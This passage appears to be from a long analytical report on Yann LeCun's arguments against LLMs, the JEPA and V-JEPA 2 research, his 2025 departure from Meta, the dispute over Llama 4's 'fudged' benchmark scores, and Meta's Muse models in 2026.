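LeCun's most mathematical argument concerns long answers. Suppose that each new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and that nothing later can bring it back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 1% and n = 100, the probability of a correct answer is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A model that is right on 99% of tokens would therefore get nearly two-thirds of its 100-token answers wrong, and an even larger share of longer ones.

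| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The slides conclude that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The formula's arithmetic is right, but its assumptions are doubtful. It treats errors as independent, which LeCun called "a very strong assumption" when he explained the formula to Fridman. Many tokens are almost certain once the model has written the ones before them, such as the last part of a long name. Mistakes tend to happen at the few tokens where the model has a real choice. If a 1,000-token answer contains ten such tokens, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and the model gets all the others right, the answer is correct about 90% of the time. The formula applies the 1% chance to every token and gives 0.004%.

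The formula also leaves no room for correction. Suppose that a model that has gone wrong has a probability r of noticing and repairing the mistake at each later step. In a long text, departures from the right track and returns to it eventually balance, and the chance of being on the right track settles at

r / (e + r)

If e is 1% and r is 10%, this is 0.10/0.11, or about 91%, however long the text becomes. The 10% is an illustration, but reasoning models do often reject earlier steps and start again. LeCun could reply that he meant only errors that can't be repaired. In that case e must be very small for a model that can revise what it has written, and the decline hardly matters at ordinary lengths.

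External checks also help. If each attempt at a program has a 37% chance of success, ten independent attempts will include at least one correct program about 99% of the time, and reliable tests can identify it.

Fridman raised a different objection, that models should tend toward the truth because true statements are common in the training text. LeCun answered that people can ask far more questions than any training could cover. He said that replacing a few words of an English question with words from another language could turn a good answer into nonsense. That was a real weakness of LLMs, but it concerns unfamiliar questions and does not show that long answers must fail.

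### The record of scaling

Fridman also pointed out that LeCun's reasoning, applied a few years earlier, would not have predicted how good LLMs became. LeCun replied that their success was an impressive demonstration of self-supervised learning, which he had promoted for years. In this method, a system learns by predicting missing parts of its data. But he acknowledged that it had been a surprise how much better the models understood language as developers made them larger.

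People who had watched this happen could sensibly bet that more computing power and data would keep bringing improvements. Some expected extraordinary results soon. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is famous for the phrase "a country of geniuses in a data center", which LeCun mocked at a 2026 conference, according to French Tech Journal. At Meta, Maverick was much better than the largest Llama 3, but Behemoth, by far the biggest Llama, disappointed the company. Since other companies were still making progress with LLMs, Behemoth's performance probably reflects Meta's methods more than the limits of the technology.

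LeCun also dismissed the newer methods. In December 2025 he said that the plan to reach superintelligence with more synthetic data, thousands of human teachers and new tweaks to reinforcement learning was "complete bullshit" and would never work (The Information Bottleneck, *EP20*, 2025). This is a claim about what LLMs can eventually achieve, so better scores can't strictly refute it, but it is also hard to test. LLMs had already overcome several of the nearer limits he described in 2024.

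### How JEPA learns

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts an abstract representation of the missing or future input, so it never has to predict the carpet. The version for video learns as follows:

1. The system takes a video clip and hides some regions of it.
2. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the visible part into lists of numbers called a representation.
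3. A second copy of the encoder turns the complete clip into a representation, which serves as the target.
4. A predictor receives the representation of the visible part and the positions of the hidden regions, and predicts the target's numbers for those regions.
5. The training adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce the difference between the predicted numbers and the target.

The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is therefore

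loss = | predictor(encoder(visible part), hidden positions) − encoder copy(full clip) |

where the bars mean adding up the absolute differences for the hidden regions. If the target for a region were (2, −1) and the predictor gave (1.5, −0.5), the loss would be 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Real representations have many more numbers.

Because the loss compares representations rather than pixels, the encoder can leave out whatever it can't predict. LeCun's example is a tree on a windy day. The representation should record that the leaves are moving, but not where each leaf is. He compares this with the gas laws, which predict pressure from temperature and volume without describing individual molecules. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes the change as a move from "generative" to "predictive" learning.

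But this freedom means the encoder could give (0, 0) for every video. The predictor would then always be right and the loss would be zero, though the system had learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. An LLM does not have this problem because its target is the actual next token in the text, which the model cannot change.

Older methods prevented collapse by also showing the system pairs of different images and pushing their representations apart, which becomes impractical when representations are large. VICReg, which LeCun helped develop, requires each number in the representation to vary from one example to another and discourages the numbers from duplicating one another. Other systems update the second encoder slowly, as a running average of the first, and prevent training from directly adjusting the target to make prediction easier. These methods work well in practice, but LeCun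 acknowledges in his slides that "we don't completely understand why it works!"

### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arms

LeCun's best evidence when he left was *V-JEPA 2*, which FAIR published in June 2025, the month Meta hired Wang. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained its encoder, which has up to 1 billion parameters, on more than 1 million hours of internet video and 1 million images. LeCun was on the core team.

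The researchers first tested what the encoder had learned from video. With a small classifier added, it identified actions in Something-Something v2, a benchmark about motion, with 77.3% accuracy. On videos of people cooking, the system predicted what the person would do one second later. Its top five predictions included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over the types of action, compared with 27.6% for the previous best system, which used an LLM and had 8 billion parameters. The new system was less accurate when predicting further ahead.

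Watching video does not teach a system what its own actions will do. The researchers therefore froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The video had no labels for the task or for whether the robot succeeded, but it came with a record of the gripper's position. The predictor learned from the video and this record how a given movement would change the representation of the scene. The researchers called the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

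To set the robot a task, they gave the system a picture of the goal. The system sampled hundreds of possible actions, predicted the representation that each would lead to, and measured how far that was from the representation of the goal picture. It kept the best candidates, sampled new ones near them and repeated this ten times. The robot carried out the chosen action, and the system planned again from the result. This is planning in the sense LeCun had in mind, because the system compares the predicted consequences of different actions before it acts.

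The researchers tried this on arms in two laboratories absent from the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements, which they had adapted with the same collection of robot video. Each figure below is the success rate over 20 attempts, ten in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
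| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

Most of these differences are much too large to be due to chance, even with so few attempts. In one of the laboratories, the team also tested a version of Cosmos, a video-generation model from Nvidia that takes the approach LeCun rejects. Cosmos needed four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates in each round. Cosmos never managed to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. This supports LeCun's view that predicting representations is more practical than predicting images. But Assran and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so specialists in that model might have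 got better results.

The experiments fell far short of clearing a dinner table. For the pick-and-place tasks, people had to supply two intermediate pictures, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination, so they had already done the higher-level planning. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions became less accurate the further ahead it looked, because it built each prediction on the last. LeCun had criticised LLMs for the same kind of compounding error. V-JEPA 2-AC copes with it by observing the real world after every action, and an LLM that runs its code and reads the error messages gets similar feedback.

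The team also connected the encoder to an LLM to answer questions about videos, and the combination set new records on several tests for models of about 8 billion parameters. LeCun had agreed with Fridman that an LLM might handle high-level plans, such as booking a plane ticket, while a JEPA dealt with physical movement. On that view, the two technologies work together, and the dispute is about which one contributes most of the intelligence.

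### LeJEPA and a simpler cure for collapse

JEPA needed an embarrassing number of tricks to prevent collapse. In *LeJEPA* (November 2025), Balestriero and LeCun compared the search for safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole. They also pointed out that collapse can be partial. The encoder may represent different videos or images differently but use only a few of the available dimensions, which wastes most of its capacity.

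Balestriero and LeCun began by asking how representations should be distributed if nobody knows what they will later be used for. Their answer is an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. If one feature varies widely and another hardly at all, a later task that depends on the second will be hard to learn from a limited number of examples. They prove that the isotropic Gaussian minimises this kind of error across broad families of tasks.

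The shape of a cloud of points in hundreds of dimensions is difficult to check directly, so the SIGReg method projects the points onto many random lines. A standard statistical test measures how far the distribution along each line is from a bell curve, and training reduces these differences along with the usual prediction loss. A collapsed encoder would put all the points in one place and fail the test on every line. SIGReg needs no slowly updated second encoder, has a single setting to balance the two goals, and takes about 50 lines of code.

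In the main test, the researchers trained a large model on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, without using the labels. They then froze the model and added a simple classifier, which identified 79% of the images correctly. That was a respectable result, but DINOv2, an earlier Meta system, had reached 86.5% with frozen features, though it had learned from far more images. LeJEPA beat DINOv2 on some specialised images, such as photographs of galaxies, when the researchers trained it directly on those.

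LeJEPA made LeCun's approach simpler and gave it a better theoretical basis. Its experiments used still images and involved no planning, so they don't show whether a JEPA can become a general world model.

### What the dispute meant inside Meta

By LeCun's account, Zuckerberg supported this research. *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, Heikkilä's interview in the *Financial Times*, reports in paraphrase, not quotation, that Zuckerberg liked the work on world models. At the 2026 conference, LeCun said that both Zuckerberg and Andrew Bosworth had backed the project, which FAIR called AMI (advanced machine intelligence) and which Joelle Pineau led until she left. He said the trouble came when Meta drew FAIR into the short-term aims of TBD Lab.

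LeCun called the people Meta had hired for its superintelligence work "completely LLM-pilled." He later explained that the "LLM-pilled" are those who believe that larger LLMs will lead to superintelligence. The term is a fair description of the recruits' expertise, since most of those Zuckerberg named in June had helped to build leading language models. But they may not all have shared that belief, because a researcher can think that LLMs are the best thing to work on now and still expect that something else will eventually be necessary.

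LeCun's complaint about the product teams concerned an earlier period. He told Heikkilä that pressure on the GenAI organisation to move faster had led to a breakdown in communication. He said his side had "a lot of new ideas", but the product teams chose what was "essentially safe and proved". "When you do this, you fall behind," he said. He doesn't say in the interview which ideas they turned down, so it is impossible to judge whether any would have helped Llama 4, though V-JEPA 2 would not have made the model much better at coding.

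The explanation is also incomplete. Llama 4's mixture-of-experts architecture and its handling of very long inputs were both new to the series, so it was not an especially cautious design. But it lacked the reasoning training that several competitors had already adopted, so Meta fell behind at least partly because it was slow to take up a proven idea. LeCun may still be right that frightened managers take fewer risks, but copying a competitor sooner would probably have helped Meta more than a new kind of architecture.

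Outsiders also saw a conflict between long-term research and catching up with competitors. Olson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, wrote that Zuckerberg had given up looking for the next breakthrough to match OpenAI. Even Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised LeCun for years, mostly sided with LeCun in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*. He argued that neither Zuckerberg nor Wang knew more about AI than LeCun, though he had a large technical reservation.

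Zuckerberg's choice is easier to defend as a business decision. Meta needed a good assistant for its apps within a year or so, and only an LLM could provide one. World models were years away from a comparable product, and some of their likely uses, such as jet engines and heavy industry, did not interest Meta. LeCun may have been right about the long run and still had nothing to offer the product teams in 2025.

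Meta had announced that it was pursuing superintelligence, while LeCun, its most famous scientist, was saying publicly that LLMs would not get there. He also dismissed the idea of hiring thousands of people to teach a model, which was much of what Scale AI, Wang's old company, did for its customers. LeCun told Heikkilä he was sure that many people at Meta, "including perhaps Alex", would have liked him to stop saying that LLMs were a dead end. He did not claim that Wang had ever asked him to stop.

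## LeCun's departure and his interview, November 2025 to January 2026

On 11 November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that LeCun had told colleagues he would leave Meta within months to start his own company. He was already in early talks to raise money for it, according to *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025). LeCun confirmed the story about a week later in a memo to staff and in posts on LinkedIn and Facebook. The Star's *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun leaving for startup* (2025) quotes the Facebook post. He would leave at the end of the year, after five years as FAIR's director and seven as chief AI scientist.

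Fortune dates this announcement to 18 November, but LeCun probably made it on Wednesday the 19th. Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) came out that day and reported that he had made the announcement on the same day. The Associated Press story in Newsday also gives Wednesday.

### A friendly announcement

In November 2025, LeCun called FAIR's impact on Meta, the field and the wider technology world "spectacular" and described creating the lab as his proudest non-technical achievement, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*.

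His stated reason for leaving was commercial. He wanted to continue AMI, the research programme on world models he had pursued with colleagues at FAIR and New York University. He expected the technology to be useful in a wide range of industries, many outside Meta's business, so an independent company was "a way to maximise its broad impact", as he wrote in his memo (quoted in NDTV's copy of the Bloomberg story). He added that Meta would be a partner in the new company and have access to its inventions. The passages that Bloomberg and the news agencies quoted contain no complaint about Llama 4, Wang or FAIR's new publishing rules.

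In December LeCun told the AI-Pulse conference that Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotized" by current generative models and that anyone who wanted to do his kind of research had to leave for Paris. On 18 December he announced on LinkedIn that Alexandre LeBrun, the founder of the French health-technology company Nabla, would be chief executive of his new company, AMI Labs. LeBrun had worked under LeCun at FAIR after Facebook bought his previous start-up, Wit.ai, according to TechCrunch's *Who's behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's 'world model' startup*.

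LeCun became executive chairman and left daily management to LeBrun. He later told the *Financial Times* that he was "too disorganized for this, and also too old". By then the company was seeking about €500 million from investors. Smith (2025) reported in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* that Meta would not invest, despite the planned partnership.

### The blunter explanation in January

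The *Financial Times* published its interview with LeCun on Friday 2 January 2026, two days after the date he had given for his departure. He said that staying at Meta had become "politically difficult". The Decoder quotes only those two words, but his other remarks suggest he was referring to disagreement over LLMs. He believed that many people at Meta wanted him to stop calling them a dead end on the way to superintelligence. He said his integrity as a scientist did not allow him to change his mind "because some dude thinks I'm wrong".

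Bloomberg had already reported the same conflict in November, citing people familiar with Meta. They said that LeCun had trouble getting resources for his projects and that his open criticism of company strategy led to clashes. They also said that, after Llama 4 disappointed experts, several employees tried to keep him away from public speaking events because they thought he no longer represented Meta's strategy and did not trust him to stay on message about LLMs. The sources are anonymous, but they spoke six weeks before the interview appeared, so LeCun probably did not invent the friction afterwards to explain his exit.

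LeCun's November explanation and his blunter one from January are compatible, since he could sincerely think that AMI belonged in an independent company and also find Meta an unpleasant place to work. But the November explanation doesn't account for the timing of his departure. World models already had uses outside Meta's business in 2022, when he presented his plan for them at a company event, and he stayed for almost four more years. The January explanation fits the timing much better, because by the autumn of 2025 he had a new manager, the division had a second chief scientist, and FAIR had less freedom to publish.

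LeCun gave a third account of his departure at the VivaTech conference in 2026. According to French Tech Journal, he decided to leave because of talk of restricting publications, in addition to Meta drawing FAIR into TBD Lab's short-term work. He insisted that he was not bitter and still had good relations with Zuckerberg and Bosworth.

This is hard to reconcile with some of the January coverage. Landymore attributes most of the departure to LeCun's "increasingly fraught relationship" with Zuckerberg and with Wang. Windows Central's *Former Chief AI Scientist calls Meta's Alexandr Wang "young and inexperienced"* also describes a strained relationship with Zuckerberg, and lists it with the manipulated benchmarks among the events that led to LeCun's exit. But the quoted remarks contain little criticism of Zuckerberg, and LeCun does not say in any reported version that he left because of the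 scores. Both articles call the exit "abrupt", although he had talked about resigning as FAIR's chief scientist in September and gave about six weeks' public notice.

### "Fudged a little bit"

In his best-known sentence, "Results were fudged a little bit," LeCun didn't say who fudged them, which results he meant or how large the effect was. Some outlets added those details themselves.

The explanation that followed is more specific, but it's unclear whether the wording is LeCun's. *'Results Were Fudged'*, on the technology news site Slashdot, quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". The Decoder paraphrases the same explanation and writes that the purpose was "to game the numbers". Slashdot may have mistaken the newspaper's own sentence for a quotation from LeCun. The outlets agree that he made the claim, so it's safest to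 attribute the substance to him but not the exact wording.

LeCun's wording could mean several things. People in the field often call the Arena a benchmark, although it has no fixed questions. If he was using the word that loosely, he may only have meant that Meta used Experimental Maverick in the Arena and another version everywhere else, which journalists had established within days of the release. He may instead have meant that Meta also tried several variants on the academic tests and published the best score for each, which would have been new and much more serious.

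Fast Company's *Yann LeCun* leans toward the more serious meaning, reporting that Meta researchers "fudged a little bit" by using different versions of both Maverick and Scout on different benchmarks. The article supplies the subject "Meta researchers", which LeCun's own sentence lacked. None of the interview quotations in other coverage names either model. Meta has acknowledged a special variant of Maverick, but nobody has shown that the company used an unreleased Scout to obtain any published score. The aggregator Briefly carries an extract from the article and adds a summary stating as fact that Meta picked the variant it expected to do best on each test.

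In April 2025 Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran the GenAI organisation, flatly denied that Meta had trained on test questions. He had written in his launch post that an experimental chat version earned the Arena score. Fast Company also makes LeCun's remark seem to contradict Al-Dahle, by reporting that he had denied that the models Meta tested were different from the ones it released. Meta can fairly be criticised for presenting the Arena score badly, but LeCun's remark doesn't show that Al-Dahle lied.

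Several outlets described the remark as a confession. The Decoder writes that LeCun "admits" the scores were misleading, and Slashdot's headline says he "confirms" manipulation. But LeCun had not worked on Llama 4 and was not speaking for Meta, so the remark was an allegation by a well-placed former colleague rather than an admission of something he did or was responsible for. Slashdot's headline also omits "a little bit", a mild phrase he may well have chosen with care.

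### Zuckerberg's anger and the "staff exodus"

LeCun said that Zuckerberg was upset and lost confidence in everyone involved "in this", and outlets disagree about what "this" was. Slashdot takes it to mean the whole release. Ngo (2026), in *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'*, follows Business Insider in tying the loss of confidence to the accusation that Meta had gamed the benchmarks, though Ngo also mentions frustration with Llama's progress. Small (2026), in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'*, cites both the model's failure and the accusation. Small's version is the most cautious, since the quoted words fit either cause and Zuckerberg had good reason to be unhappy about both.

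In his reported remarks, LeCun also doesn't say whether Zuckerberg approved the Arena entry beforehand or learned about the special variant from the press. At the end of April 2025, Zuckerberg calmly described the tuning on a podcast as something his team could easily do. One Slashdot reader suspected that managers had given the team impossible goals and pointed out that, if so, Zuckerberg's anger would not show that the leadership was blameless. The reasoning is sound, but the suspicion about Meta is only a guess. LeCun said that pressure to move faster had damaged communication between the research and product groups, so by his account the trouble did not start with the people who ran the tests.

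He added that "a lot of people have left" and that many of those who remained would leave too. CNBC's *AI godfather says Meta's new 29-year-old AI boss is 'inexperienced'* (2026) described this as a warning of a "staff exodus". Small went further, writing that, according to LeCun, Wang "will trigger" the exodus. But in The Decoder, Slashdot and the body of Small's article, the remark directly follows LeCun's comment about the sidelined GenAI organisation. He was most likely talking about the old Llama staff, who had lost their main task, and he did not name Wang as the cause.

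eWEEK's *AI Godfather Slams Meta's $300M Bet on 29-Year-Old Boss* (2026) supports the exodus story with real departures. At least eight people left Meta Superintelligence Labs in its first two months. Avi Verma and Ethan Knight went back to OpenAI, where both had worked, and Rishabh Agarwal, whom Meta had hired from Google DeepMind, left after five months. eWEEK also gives Meta's retention rate for AI staff as 64%, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind. These figures suggest that Meta had trouble keeping AI researchers. But the three people eWEEK names had come from competitors, so their departures show nothing about what happened to the people who built Llama 4.

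Windows Central makes the same mistake as Landymore about who built Llama 4, and writes that Zuckerberg had put pressure on LeCun's own "division". It also repeats a whole sentence of Landymore's about how Llama began, including a missing "to" after "ordered LeCun", so the two articles are not independent readings of the interview and their agreement does not confirm the claim.

### What he said about Wang

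LeCun's criticism of Wang, usually shortened to "young" and "inexperienced", attracted the most headlines. In the full quotation, LeCun first praised Wang: "He learns fast, he knows what he doesn't know." He then said that Wang had "no experience with research or how you practice research", or with what would attract or repel a researcher.

Ngo and The Decoder quote the praise. Benzinga's *Former Meta Scientist Says Mark Zuckerberg's New AI Chief Is 'Young'* paraphrases it and adds that LeCun called Wang intelligent, a word not in the other quotations. eWEEK and Small leave the praise out. The omission changes the meaning a good deal, because someone who learns quickly and knows the limits of his knowledge may do well in a job he has not done before.

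The criticism fits Wang's career, but LeCun made a more interesting point: a manager without a research background may not notice which rules will drive researchers away. The extra review that FAIR's researchers faced before sharing their work is a plausible example, though LeCun did not cite it in his quoted remarks about Wang, and it's unclear whether Wang introduced it.

The interviewer also asked about having a much younger boss. LeCun, who was 53 when he joined Facebook, answered that the average engineer there was 27 at the time and that he had been twice that age. The interviewer replied that those engineers had not been telling him what to do. In Landymore's account, LeCun answered, "Alex isn't telling me what to do either." He added that nobody tells a researcher what to do, and said, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do."

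In the full answer, LeCun denies that Wang had given him any orders, and Ngo and Benzinga both report it that way. Many reports quote only the end, which makes it sound as if Wang had been giving LeCun orders and LeCun had refused to take them. Landymore, who quotes the exchange in full, writes that LeCun "sneered" and had let his true feelings show. He may be right about the tone, since "a researcher like me" is immodest, but LeCun's complaint about the arrangement can't have been that Wang controlled his daily work.

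He was more guarded about the enormous pay packages Meta had offered to researchers from other companies, telling the newspaper, "The future will say whether that was a good idea or not." Small nevertheless opens by reporting that, according to LeCun, Meta's AI shake-up "is backfiring". LeCun did think the new recruits were working on the wrong technology for superintelligence.

### How much LeCun could know

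LeCun was much better placed to know some of these things than others. The table separates his main claims by how he could have learned them and what other evidence supports them.

| Claim | How LeCun could know | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The scores were "fudged a little bit" | From colleagues or the press; he doesn't say | Strong for the Arena score |
| The team used different models for different benchmarks | From colleagues or the press; he doesn't say | Strong for the Arena, unproven for other tests |
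| Zuckerberg was upset and lost confidence in those involved | Perhaps from Zuckerberg, whom he knew well | The reorganisation fits, but Zuckerberg has not confirmed it |
| Zuckerberg sidelined the GenAI organisation | He worked at Meta while it happened | Memos and press reports confirm most of it |
| Product teams passed over FAIR's ideas | Direct experience, from FAIR's side | Former employees describe a similar gap |
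| Wang lacked research experience | He reported to Wang for about six months | Wang's career |

LeCun's account is weakest on the benchmark scores. The Decoder reported that he had disclaimed any real part in Llama in a post on X around the time of Meta's October job cuts. He posted this before the interview, so he did not invent his distance from Llama to avoid blame for the fudging. But that distance also means he probably did not see anyone choose the variants or run the tests. In the reported remarks, he names no test, variant or person, and cites no document or conversation as his source.

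When Llama 4 came out, LeCun reported to Chris Cox, who also oversaw the GenAI organisation. In that position, he could easily have heard from people who had done the work that the team had chosen its models to suit the tests. He could also have read about Experimental Maverick in The Verge.

LeCun's remark that the team used different models for different benchmarks therefore adds little to the case for wider manipulation. It fits about equally well whether Meta used a special variant only in the Arena or chose a separate one for every test. The independent tests of Released Maverick, which roughly matched Meta's main academic scores, are better evidence.

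LeCun also had reasons to make Llama 4 look bad. He was asking investors for hundreds of millions of euros to build an alternative to LLMs, and the failure of a famous LLM helped his pitch. Dishonest scores helped it less directly, because they are the fault of the people who report them and don't show that the technology has reached a limit. He also had a more personal motive, because the GenAI organisation had competed with FAIR for money and computing power, and FAIR had lost some of its independence to the work that replaced Llama.

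His new company, AMI Labs, would also have to compete with Meta for researchers. TechCrunch expected the overlap in staff between the two to grow, and reported that Laurent Solly, Meta's vice-president for Europe until December, would join AMI. When LeCun said that Meta's AI chief didn't understand what attracts researchers, he was also promoting his own lab to them.

LeCun also had some reason to hold back. He had announced Meta as a partner and, a few weeks later, named it as a possible first customer. He had little to gain by accusing the company of dishonesty, especially over a nine-month-old model he hadn't built. His wording was mild, and no outlet reports that he repeated the rumour about training on test questions, which he could have done to damage Meta further.

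LeCun's account of the broad facts seems believable. Meta did present a flattering score from a model that nobody could download, and the organisation behind that model did lose control of Meta's next flagship model. His remark about Zuckerberg's mood is harder to check, but he knew Zuckerberg well and had no obvious reason to invent it. His claim about multiple benchmarks still needs confirmation from someone with first-hand knowledge.

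### Replies and reactions

Meta did not immediately respond when Benzinga asked for comment on the interview. In November, a Meta spokesperson had confirmed to Bloomberg that LeCun was leaving. The coverage by Ngo, Landymore, Small, Windows Central and eWEEK includes no reply from Wang, Al-Dahle or anyone else who worked on Llama 4.

Meta had little to gain by responding. It had acknowledged the special variant in April 2025, and a public argument with its most famous former scientist would only have brought the subject back into the news. Al-Dahle and his colleagues had even less to gain. The silence is therefore not an admission, but it meant that readers heard only LeCun's side, and nothing from the people who could have said exactly which model produced each score.

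The most substantial criticism of LeCun came from a journalist, in Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026). The journalist agreed that larger LLMs would not produce superintelligence, calling this view "more or less consensus", but argued that LeCun was wrong to think it mattered. In the journalist's view, Meta's talk of superintelligence was marketing, and the company needed good LLMs because every large technology company now had to have them.

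This is a strong defence of Meta's strategy as a business decision. It doesn't answer LeCun's complaint that a research laboratory should not have to serve that strategy, and Semafor partly agreed with him. It warned that the AI boom might slow breakthroughs, whereas in the previous decade companies had given leading academics huge resources and let them publish immediately. The claim of a consensus is more doubtful, because LeCun spent much of January complaining that nearly everyone in the industry believed the opposite. Some of the disagreement may be explained by the fact that Semafor was talking about building ever larger clusters of chips, while LeCun objected to basing the whole effort on LLMs.

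### The interviews of late January

In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 22 January, LeCun said, "I can do management, but I don't like doing it," as quoted in *Meta's former chief scientist Yann LeCun says he hated being a manager*. Since he disliked management, he is unlikely to have resented Wang for getting a job he had wanted himself. A loss of influence over Meta's research better explains his irritation.

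According to TechCrunch, he also told the magazine that Meta could well be AMI's first client. This was consistent with the partnership he had announced in November, and it suggests that he still hoped to work with Meta after the *Financial Times* interview.

Four days later, *The New York Times* published an interview by Cade Metz in which LeCun, who had called Meta's new recruits "LLM-pilled" three weeks earlier, said, "The entire industry has been L.L.M.-pilled." He described a "herd effect" in which everybody in Silicon Valley has to work on the same thing, and suggested that more creative Chinese companies could reach human-level AI first. New Savanna's blog post *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026) quotes the interview at length, including these remarks.

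LeCun repeated his technical case against LLMs, telling Metz that they "absolutely cannot" plan what they are going to do and that their mistakes accumulate as tasks become more complex. He said he had held this view "from the beginning", which is roughly true, since he was already promoting world models before ChatGPT came out.

The passages that New Savanna quotes do not mention Llama 4's scores or Wang again. NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026), a short notice of the interview from the university where he teaches, does not mention Meta. In these later remarks, LeCun neither withdrew the word "fudged" nor elaborated on it.

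## Meta's AI under Alexandr Wang in 2026

In January 2026 LeCun said that Wang had no experience of research and that many people still at Meta would leave. Wang was still chief AI officer on 23 November, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026), and by then Meta had released a family of new LLMs called Muse, which ranked considerably higher than Llama 4 had. This is a good record for someone hired to build language models, but LeCun's doubts were about research and researchers, and there is much less evidence about those.

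### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

The first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, a year and three days after Llama 4. A team led by Wang built it in nine months under the code name Avocado, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). It accepts text, speech and images as input and responds in text. It is a reasoning model, which Meta had lacked in 2025.

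Muse Spark scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. LabIndex, a site that catalogues AI models, lists it as fourth in the world at the time, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 57 each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 53. Muse Spark used 58 million output tokens to complete the tests, compared with 120 million for GPT-5.4. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, found that the model led on some health and image tests but fell short in coding and in agentic work, where a model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps.

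Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark closed, which ended the policy LeCun had fought for with Llama 2. Businesses that relied on downloading Meta's best model could no longer do so. In July, Meta began selling access through its first paid API, a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to a model. It still released open weights for Muse Glimmer, a model for agents that run on a user's own machine, which came out in August under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* page.

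Updates to Spark followed quickly. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, reported Meta's claim that version 1.1, released on 9 July, surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, also from DeepLearning.AI, judged version 1.1 strong at using tools but roughly second-tier overall, and cheaper than its peers. Meta released version 1.2 in August with Muse Code, its coding agent. Version 1.3 followed on 2 September at the same price as 1.2, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

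On 12 October Meta released two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, trained at its new Prometheus data centre. Developers can use the standard Wonder through the API. Only people who pay at least $50 a month for Muse Code can use Wonder Full, the stronger of the two. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reported that Wonder Full scored 56 on the Intelligence Index at launch. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.

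| Model | Date in 2026 | Access | Result on the Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Closed; in Meta's own apps | 52, fourth |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Paid API; the tested setting was for partners only | 62, third |
| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Closed; Muse Code subscribers | 56, joint second |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Closed; paid API and Muse Code | 44 on the new version of the index |
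| Muse Ember | 9 November | Paid API and Muse Code | 36 on the new version of the index |

Artificial Analysis keeps replacing the tests in its index, so the fall from 62 to 56 to 44 doesn't mean that Meta's models got worse. Its home page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, records new versions on 4 and 7 September, just after Artificial Analysis had tested Spark 1.3. The biggest revision came on 27 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced an index in which tests with private questions or answers made up 60% of the score. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 53 in mid-October to 57 on the new index, while Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both.

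Ranks are a better guide, and Meta's looked worse on the new index. Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was sixth with 50. So Wonder Full, which had tied for second two weeks earlier, must have either scored 50 or less or not been included. The standard Wonder scored 44, below the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46.

The scores of 56 and 44 belong to different models, so the difference between them doesn't establish a repeat of Llama 4, which did well on public tests and badly on private ones. To check for that pattern, someone would have to compare the same version of Wonder on the old and new indexes.

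Meta has done better with small models. Muse Ember matches Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on the new index at about a third of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Its main weakness is knowledge. It answered only 21% of a set of factual questions correctly, but rarely made things up because it declined to answer 64%.

### Zuckerberg's backing and the Muse agent

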